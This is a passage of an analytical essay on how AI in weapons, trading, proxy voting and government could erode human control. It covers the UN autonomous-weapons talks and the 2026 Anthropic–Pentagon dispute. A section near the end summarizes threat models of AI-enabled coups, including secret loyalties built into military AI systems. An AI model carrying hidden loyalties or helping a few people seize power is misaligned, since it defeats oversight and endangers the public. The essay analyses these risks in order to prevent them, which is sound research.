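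But the conference is held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia delayed the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

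On November 21, the delegates announced a compromise under which they will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had also insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Thöni still expects the work to separate forbidden weapons from those that states may use under rules. The result could be a treaty or a set of recommendations, and any member can veto it.

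The opponents gave different reasons. At the September meeting, Russia argued that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Türkiye told the United Nations experts that it rejected any reading of their text that would require constant human control of a weapon. India did not want to stigmatize the technology and pointed out that countries face different threats. The United States focused on clarifying how existing law applies and proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply it.

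Russia is right that autonomous weapons do not operate in a legal vacuum. Its last argument, for letting each state define human control for itself, is the weakest as an answer to gradual disempowerment. Each state could then loosen its definition whenever a rival seems to be ahead, and none could accuse another of breaking a promise.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army can also use its terms to limit how the army uses it. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how much power a supplier should have to set such limits.

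Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the military's classified networks. The company's terms ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses by February 27. He threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable.

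The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in either use. It objected to letting a private company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but have no say over Anthropic's terms, and a company could use the same power to impose much less popular limits. But a buyer who doesn't want to do something loses little by promising not to.

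About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude in it. If the military needs months to replace a model it considers a security risk, it is already fairly dependent on that model.

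Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco on March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and Hegseth's declaration. She reasoned that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, and noted that the Pentagon could have just stopped using Claude. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related declaration made under a different law. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war. Both rulings covered only what should happen while the litigation continued, and neither decided whether a supplier may limit how an army uses AI.

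The case also showed how little a supplier can see of how its model is used. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no such access once the model was running on the military's own systems. If that is true, Anthropic also could not have known whether anyone was breaking its terms. It caught the Russian freelancers who built swarm software only because they used its commercial service.

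Hours after the deadline, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The wording OpenAI published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone. But American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon writes that policy. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the limit without changing the contract, unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing. Anthropic's limit did not depend on Pentagon policy, but it restrained only Anthropic, and only for as long as the company thought its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

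### Can anyone check the software?

Arms control has usually relied on things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which warheads give off whether or not their owner wants them to.

Software gives off nothing comparable. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator's approval, then install a different program after they left. Handing over the code would help only a little, because a model trained to recognize targets consists of millions of numbers that researchers cannot yet interpret well enough to convince every side. Governments are unlikely to hand over their code anyway. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source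 code or training data.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI, because large computers are harder to hide than programs. They present this as an idea to test. Monitoring might work for a system that helps command a whole army, but it would probably miss drones like those at Zaporizhzhia, whose computers are small and cheap.

Evidence collected after an attack may be more useful. Ukrainian experts learned a lot from those drones' missing antennas and unencrypted code, but Russia could easily fix both mistakes. A treaty could instead require every weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved each attack and when. Investigators could then check a disputed strike without seeing how the software works. The record would prove that someone approved the strike, but not that they considered it carefully, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target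 would still meet the requirement.

The ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent for rules on military AI. Governments agreed to the ban in the 1970s but have never agreed on a system of inspections, partly because the same laboratories can do civilian research. Military AI has the same problem, since the software that finds a tank is closely related to the software that finds a car.

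### What happens if a rival stays out?

If the talks on autonomous weapons fail in 2028, the countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, without Russia or the United States. Governments did this with landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never signed. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks this way, because the armies that matter most might ignore the resulting treaty.

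The landmine treaty also shows how such a ban can weaken. Several European members have withdrawn because of threats from Russia, as ThePrint notes. They followed the ban for years while war seemed unlikely, then left when they thought they might have to fight an army that had never accepted it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be under more pressure than the landmine treaty if the weapons gave armies outside it an advantage in speed.

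Governments have had more success with blinding lasers. In 1995, members of the convention under which the autonomous weapons talks now take place banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined. But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Autonomous weapons that target vehicles and radars are already too useful for armies to give up as easily. A ban on those that target people may still hold, since few armies depend on them yet, but it will become harder to achieve as they spread.

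Fujimoto and Benz argue that each country has an interest in its enemies keeping humans in control of decisions about force, even if it doesn't trust those humans. A government that accepts this might offer to join a rival in limits that it would never adopt alone. It would still need a way to tell whether the rival was keeping to them.

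## Would machine control of trading and weapons spread to the economy and the state?

Machine control of trading and weapons would cause people to lose control of society as a whole only if machines also took over slower decisions, such as which companies get money and who runs them, or replaced the soldiers and taxpayers whose cooperation governments need.

### From share prices to factories

A company's share price affects how cheaply it can raise money. Suppose a company with 20 million shares needs $100 million for a factory. At $50 a share it has to sell two million new shares, which leaves the existing owners with 91% of the company. At $25 it has to sell four million, which leaves them with 83%, and they may decide the factory isn't worth it. Managers also learn from prices. If the price falls after they announce a plan, investors may know something they don't. *Price Informativeness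 and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2007) found that companies' investment followed their share prices more closely when those prices contained more of investors' private information.

Very fast trading probably does little to spread machine control to the wider economy, because boards don't cancel factories over a price that lasts five seconds. In 2010, for example, Accenture's shares fell to one cent and recovered before its directors could have met.

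Fast programs might still make prices a worse guide in the long run. An investor has less reason to spend a month studying a company if programs detect the investor's first purchases and drive up the price of later ones. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, found that a share's price reflected less of the company's results before their announcement when the share had more algorithmic trading.

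AI that chose whole portfolios would matter more, because it would replace the investors who judge what a company is worth. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that rejects its AI's advice, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. That fall is a useful warning to owners who only want profit, but owners who also want something else, such as keeping human managers, lose control if they can no longer afford it.

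Lenders can stop a project even more directly, especially at small companies that have no traded shares. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 30% of sound borrowers. If the banks judge independently, all five refuse the same sound borrower about one time in 400. If they all use the same model, they all refuse the same 30%. The mistake would be hard to notice because nobody could observe the businesses that would have opened with those loans.

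### Who votes the shares?

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on mergers and executive pay, so a machine that cast their votes would influence who runs the largest companies. Asset managers cast many of these votes for savers and have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that research each vote and recommend how to cast it. The two largest advisers are ISS and Glass Lewis.

In 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which oversees $4.3 trillion, replaced these advisers with its own AI-assisted research for American companies. Its platform, Proxy IQ, analyzes data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives portfolio managers recommendations, according to a law firm's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes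 a more limited role for AI, which helps to assess filings, collect data and summarize research, while staff decide how to vote. Since April 1, the company has used outside advisers' research on American votes only in exceptional cases, such as conflicts of interest.

Proxy IQ is therefore a decision-support system, and its influence depends on how carefully staff review its work. In 2025 the company voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide and ended the year with 31 stewardship specialists. At ten minutes per proposal, each specialist would need about 68 eight-hour days, so careful review is possible, particularly as portfolio managers and analysts share the work. Staff met with Tesla four times before voting for a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion for its chief executive. They are unlikely to review the reappointment of an auditor as closely, so AI will probably have the most influence on routine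 votes.

JPMorgan's staff used to get recommendations from a human adviser, so the change did not simply move decisions from people to machines. Many investors had already stopped thinking about their votes. *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* (Shu, 2020) found that the share of ISS customers who blindly followed its advice rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of the SEC's investment management division said that many firms use an adviser's recommendations as their default, and that overriding any default takes effort.

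Some funds may follow their proxy adviser less blindly than it seems. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* that 80% of funds receive customized recommendations, which differ substantially from the adviser's standard ones. A fund that sets its own voting policy and then follows the resulting advice is much like the pension fund's trader, who sets the limits for a program.

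*Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a study of more than 65 million votes by 14,582 funds from 2008 to 2021, found that automatic voting was common but rarely changed the result of corporate elections. That could change if several of the largest asset managers came to rely on similar AI models, since they would then tend to vote the same way.

Voting patterns did not obviously shift in the first season after JPMorgan's change. Morningstar found that rule changes and the retreat from proxy advisers had mainly reduced the number of shareholder resolutions that came to a vote, and had affected support for them much less. But such totals can't show who made the decisions, because an AI that imitated the staff's past votes would produce the same totals.

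### Giving votes back to savers

Regulators are now encouraging asset managers to give up some of their voting power. On December 1, 2026, the SEC confirmed that investment advisers need not vote at all if their clients agree (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). They can also vote in the same proportions as other shareholders, or let the savers in a fund decide how to vote.

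When index funds copy other shareholders' votes, those shareholders gain power. If index funds own 30% of a company and split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, an investor with 20% of the shares controls 20/70, or about 29%, of the vote.

More savers are choosing how the shares in their funds are voted, but they still delegate the individual votes. The asset manager Vanguard had 507,000 savers in its voting program in July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Each saver picks a general policy that determines how their shares are voted. The most popular policy, with 38% of selections weighted by assets, is to side with the company's board. Savers who pick it replace Vanguard's judgment with a rule that favors the directors whom shareholder votes are supposed to hold to account.

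Few savers could study thousands of proposals themselves. The SEC official suggested that AI agents could assess proposals against an investor's stated values, almost for free, as long as people reviewed the output. Such an agent could give savers more influence than they have ever had, but those who never check how it votes could end up with less than they think.

### Why rulers bargain

Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument about states on the work of historical sociologist Charles Tilly. European rulers needed men and money for wars, but their subjects could hide, riot or refuse to pay. Rulers often found it easier to offer something in return, such as a parliament that had to consent to taxes. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men after conscripting millions for the First World War.

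AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens for money and force. If automated companies paid most of the taxes, the government would lose less by neglecting workers, and if machines did most of the fighting, it would need fewer soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would then have less reason to respect voters' rights.

However, being needed does not guarantee rights. In the early 19th century, the Russian empire conscripted serfs for 25-year terms and gave them no say in government. Citizens also don't necessarily lose their rights when the army stops needing most of them. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its active-duty forces now make up less than half a percent of the population, yet Americans kept the vote. But they also kept working and paying taxes, so this example doesn't show what would happen if AI removed the need for both soldiers and workers.

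### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers can also limit a ruler by disobeying. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an attack on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were resisting them. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to take part. Other commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons that followed orders would have given the plotters a better chance.

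One officer's refusal may not be enough to stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him from command and imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. Soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

This suggests that machines could make a difference long before an army is fully automated. Suppose 5,000 of an army's 100,000 soldiers would be willing to fire on a crowd. A ruler who needs 20,000 soldiers to hold the capital can't rely on those 5,000 alone. If drones and surveillance reduce the number needed to 4,000, the ruler can use only willing soldiers and leave the rest in their barracks.

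The drones used in Ukraine are a long way from this. They can hit a fuel tank, but they can't arrest an organizer or guard a ministry, and the people who maintain and supply them could also refuse to do so. Surveillance may become a problem sooner, because a government that can identify protest leaders early needs fewer troops to suppress protests.

Fujimoto and Benz treat Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 as an act of disobedience, and ask whether military AI could allow people to disobey in the same way. They suggest that if a system is too dangerous to allow disobedience, people should question whether to build it at all. Engineers could also train the machine itself to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls its updates could remove that training faster than a ruler could change an officer's conscience.

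### Hired soldiers and oil money

Rulers who need their citizens less than others do offer a rough test of Tilly's argument. When mass protests began in Bahrain in February 2011, the monarchy had oil income and security forces that included many recruits from abroad. In March those forces cleared the protesters' camp, while Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government. The monarchy survived, as the argument would predict. But it still depended on people, including foreign governments that could have demanded something in return.

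The 17th-century Dutch Republic also hired many of its soldiers abroad, but wealthy merchants shared power there, partly because the state depended on their taxes and loans. A government that doesn't need its citizens to fight may therefore still have to bargain with those who fund it, who in the Dutch case were a small part of the population.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. The statistical evidence on these states is disputed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, for example,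 was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Oil money may therefore help autocrats stay in power but leave established democracies intact. AI could be more dangerous than oil because it could replace the work of citizens, which Norway still needs. But Norway shows that a country can decide in advance who will benefit from a new source of wealth, while its citizens can still insist on it.

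### Would a few people take control?

A rival view is that power will pass to the people who command the machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

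Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in this way, but they think everyone, including the owners, could instead lose power.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power by a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can change course afterwards?** | Nobody, including owners and rulers | Those who command the machines |
| **How quickly does it happen?** | Over years or decades | Perhaps in days, after long preparation |
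| **Does it help if machines obey?** | Not enough, because their owners still compete | No, if they also obey unlawful orders |
| **What would be a warning sign?** | Leaders want to delegate less but can't | Fewer people control the most capable systems |
| **What might prevent it?** | Shared limits on delegation, preserved skills | Audits, wider access, machines that refuse unlawful orders |

JPMorgan's voting platform fits the second view better, in a mild form. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that JPMorgan may be becoming a new gatekeeper by taking over the machinery of shareholder voting. Clients can move their money elsewhere, but the platform has given influence to people at JPMorgan, who can change it or switch it off. Israeli commanders likewise decided how Lavender's scores would lead to attacks.

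This doesn't settle the dispute, because early adopters of AI would gain under either view. The views differ on what happens when those adopters later try to delegate less. If JPMorgan returned to human research in ten years and lost only a little money, its managers would still be in control. If they wanted to return and could not, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' view.

Measures to stop people losing control to machines can make it easier for a few people to seize power, and the reverse is also true. Requiring a commander to approve every attack keeps a person in control, but it could help a coup if one commander controlled an entire automated army. Giving many companies and countries access to powerful AI prevents a monopoly, but it also creates more rivals who feel they must delegate to keep up. Requiring people from several institutions to approve any use of automated force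 inside a country might reduce both dangers. This would be slow, but a government facing a protest, unlike one facing a missile, usually has time to wait.

### How skills and alternatives disappear

People can lose a skill within months of handing it to a machine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The patients differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

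People who rely on automation can lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next without the automation. Traders who supervised programs for years might similarly remember how to enter an order but lose their sense of a reasonable price. A firm would find this loss harder to notice, because the traders would still look competent.

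The human alternative to a machine can also disappear. In 2015, the owner of Chicago's main futures exchanges closed most of its trading pits, where people shouted orders to each other. It closed most of the others during the pandemic and decided in 2021 not to reopen them. A trader who missed the pits could not bring them back alone, because a pit works only if many traders return.

If a supplier fails, all the organizations that rely on it may need an alternative at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Fujimoto and Benz describe a possible equivalent in public health, an AI system that looks for outbreaks in hospital reports and wastewater. A country that came to depend on this system alone could lose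 the range of experts that reliable monitoring needs.

Attempts to take work back from machines may also meet political resistance. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of entrepreneurs, workers and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on AI. They would have reason to defend it against the people it had put out of work.

### When people took work back

Organizations have sometimes reversed automation without a disaster forcing them to. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began hiring people for customer service again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation.

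Klarna and the academy show that people can reverse automation, but both did so in fields where it carried fairly little risk. Each could act alone because it faced no rival that would ruin it for being slower. Klarna could also find workers because other companies still employed people in the same job, and the academy could still find people to teach the old method. A market maker that went back to human traders could be ruined by faster rivals, as could an army that gave up automated missile defense during a war.

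### What could be counted

Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define gradual disempowerment formally for armed forces, and to use methods such as long-term studies to look for it before the worst effects occur. They don't specify what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital, and tracking the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

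Those figures would describe a whole society. A trading firm or a military headquarters could measure its own control more directly.

| Measure | In trading | In targeting | Public data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that people review | Trades or investment plans approved by staff | Targets approved by an officer | British surveys of AI use in finance; little for armed forces |
| Time per review | From recommendation to approval | From proposal to approval | Isolated accounts, such as the 20 seconds for Lavender |
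| Overrides that proved right | Rejected trades that would have lost money | Refused targets that turned out to be wrong | Experiments, but no regular series from real operations |
| Time an organization can run without the system | How long a desk can trade by hand | How long a unit can fight without it | Some resilience tests in finance; little for armed forces |

Any one of these figures can mislead. Suppose an officer reviews 40 targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes, and two years later reviews 800, or one every 36 seconds. A person still reviews 100% of the targets, and only the time per review shows the change. If a regulator then set a minimum time, officers might just leave each target on the screen for longer.

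Human overrides of machine decisions are easier to judge in trading than in war. If a trader rejects a purchase at $50 and the share falls to $45, the firm can calculate what it saved, but an army may never learn who was inside a house that an officer refused to bomb. The army would have to rely partly on planting errors in the machine's recommendations and checking whether officers catch them. A company could similarly test its directors by counting how many flaws they catch in proposals to give AI agents executive power. The test material for *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) includes such proposals, some with a hidden flaw such as no limit on what the agent can spend.

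How long an organization can run without a system is the closest measure of whether people can take back the task. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruptions to their important services within limits they set themselves. But a bank can meet a limit by restarting its software quickly, which doesn't test whether the staff could manage without it.

A more revealing test would be to switch the AI off for one day a year, in simulation if necessary, and record how much of the normal work people complete. If a trading desk managed 60% in the first year and 20% five years later, its staff would be losing the ability to take the work back, even if there had been no accident. An army could run the same test in exercises, but it would probably keep the results secret because an enemy could use them to estimate how much damage an attack on the AI would do.
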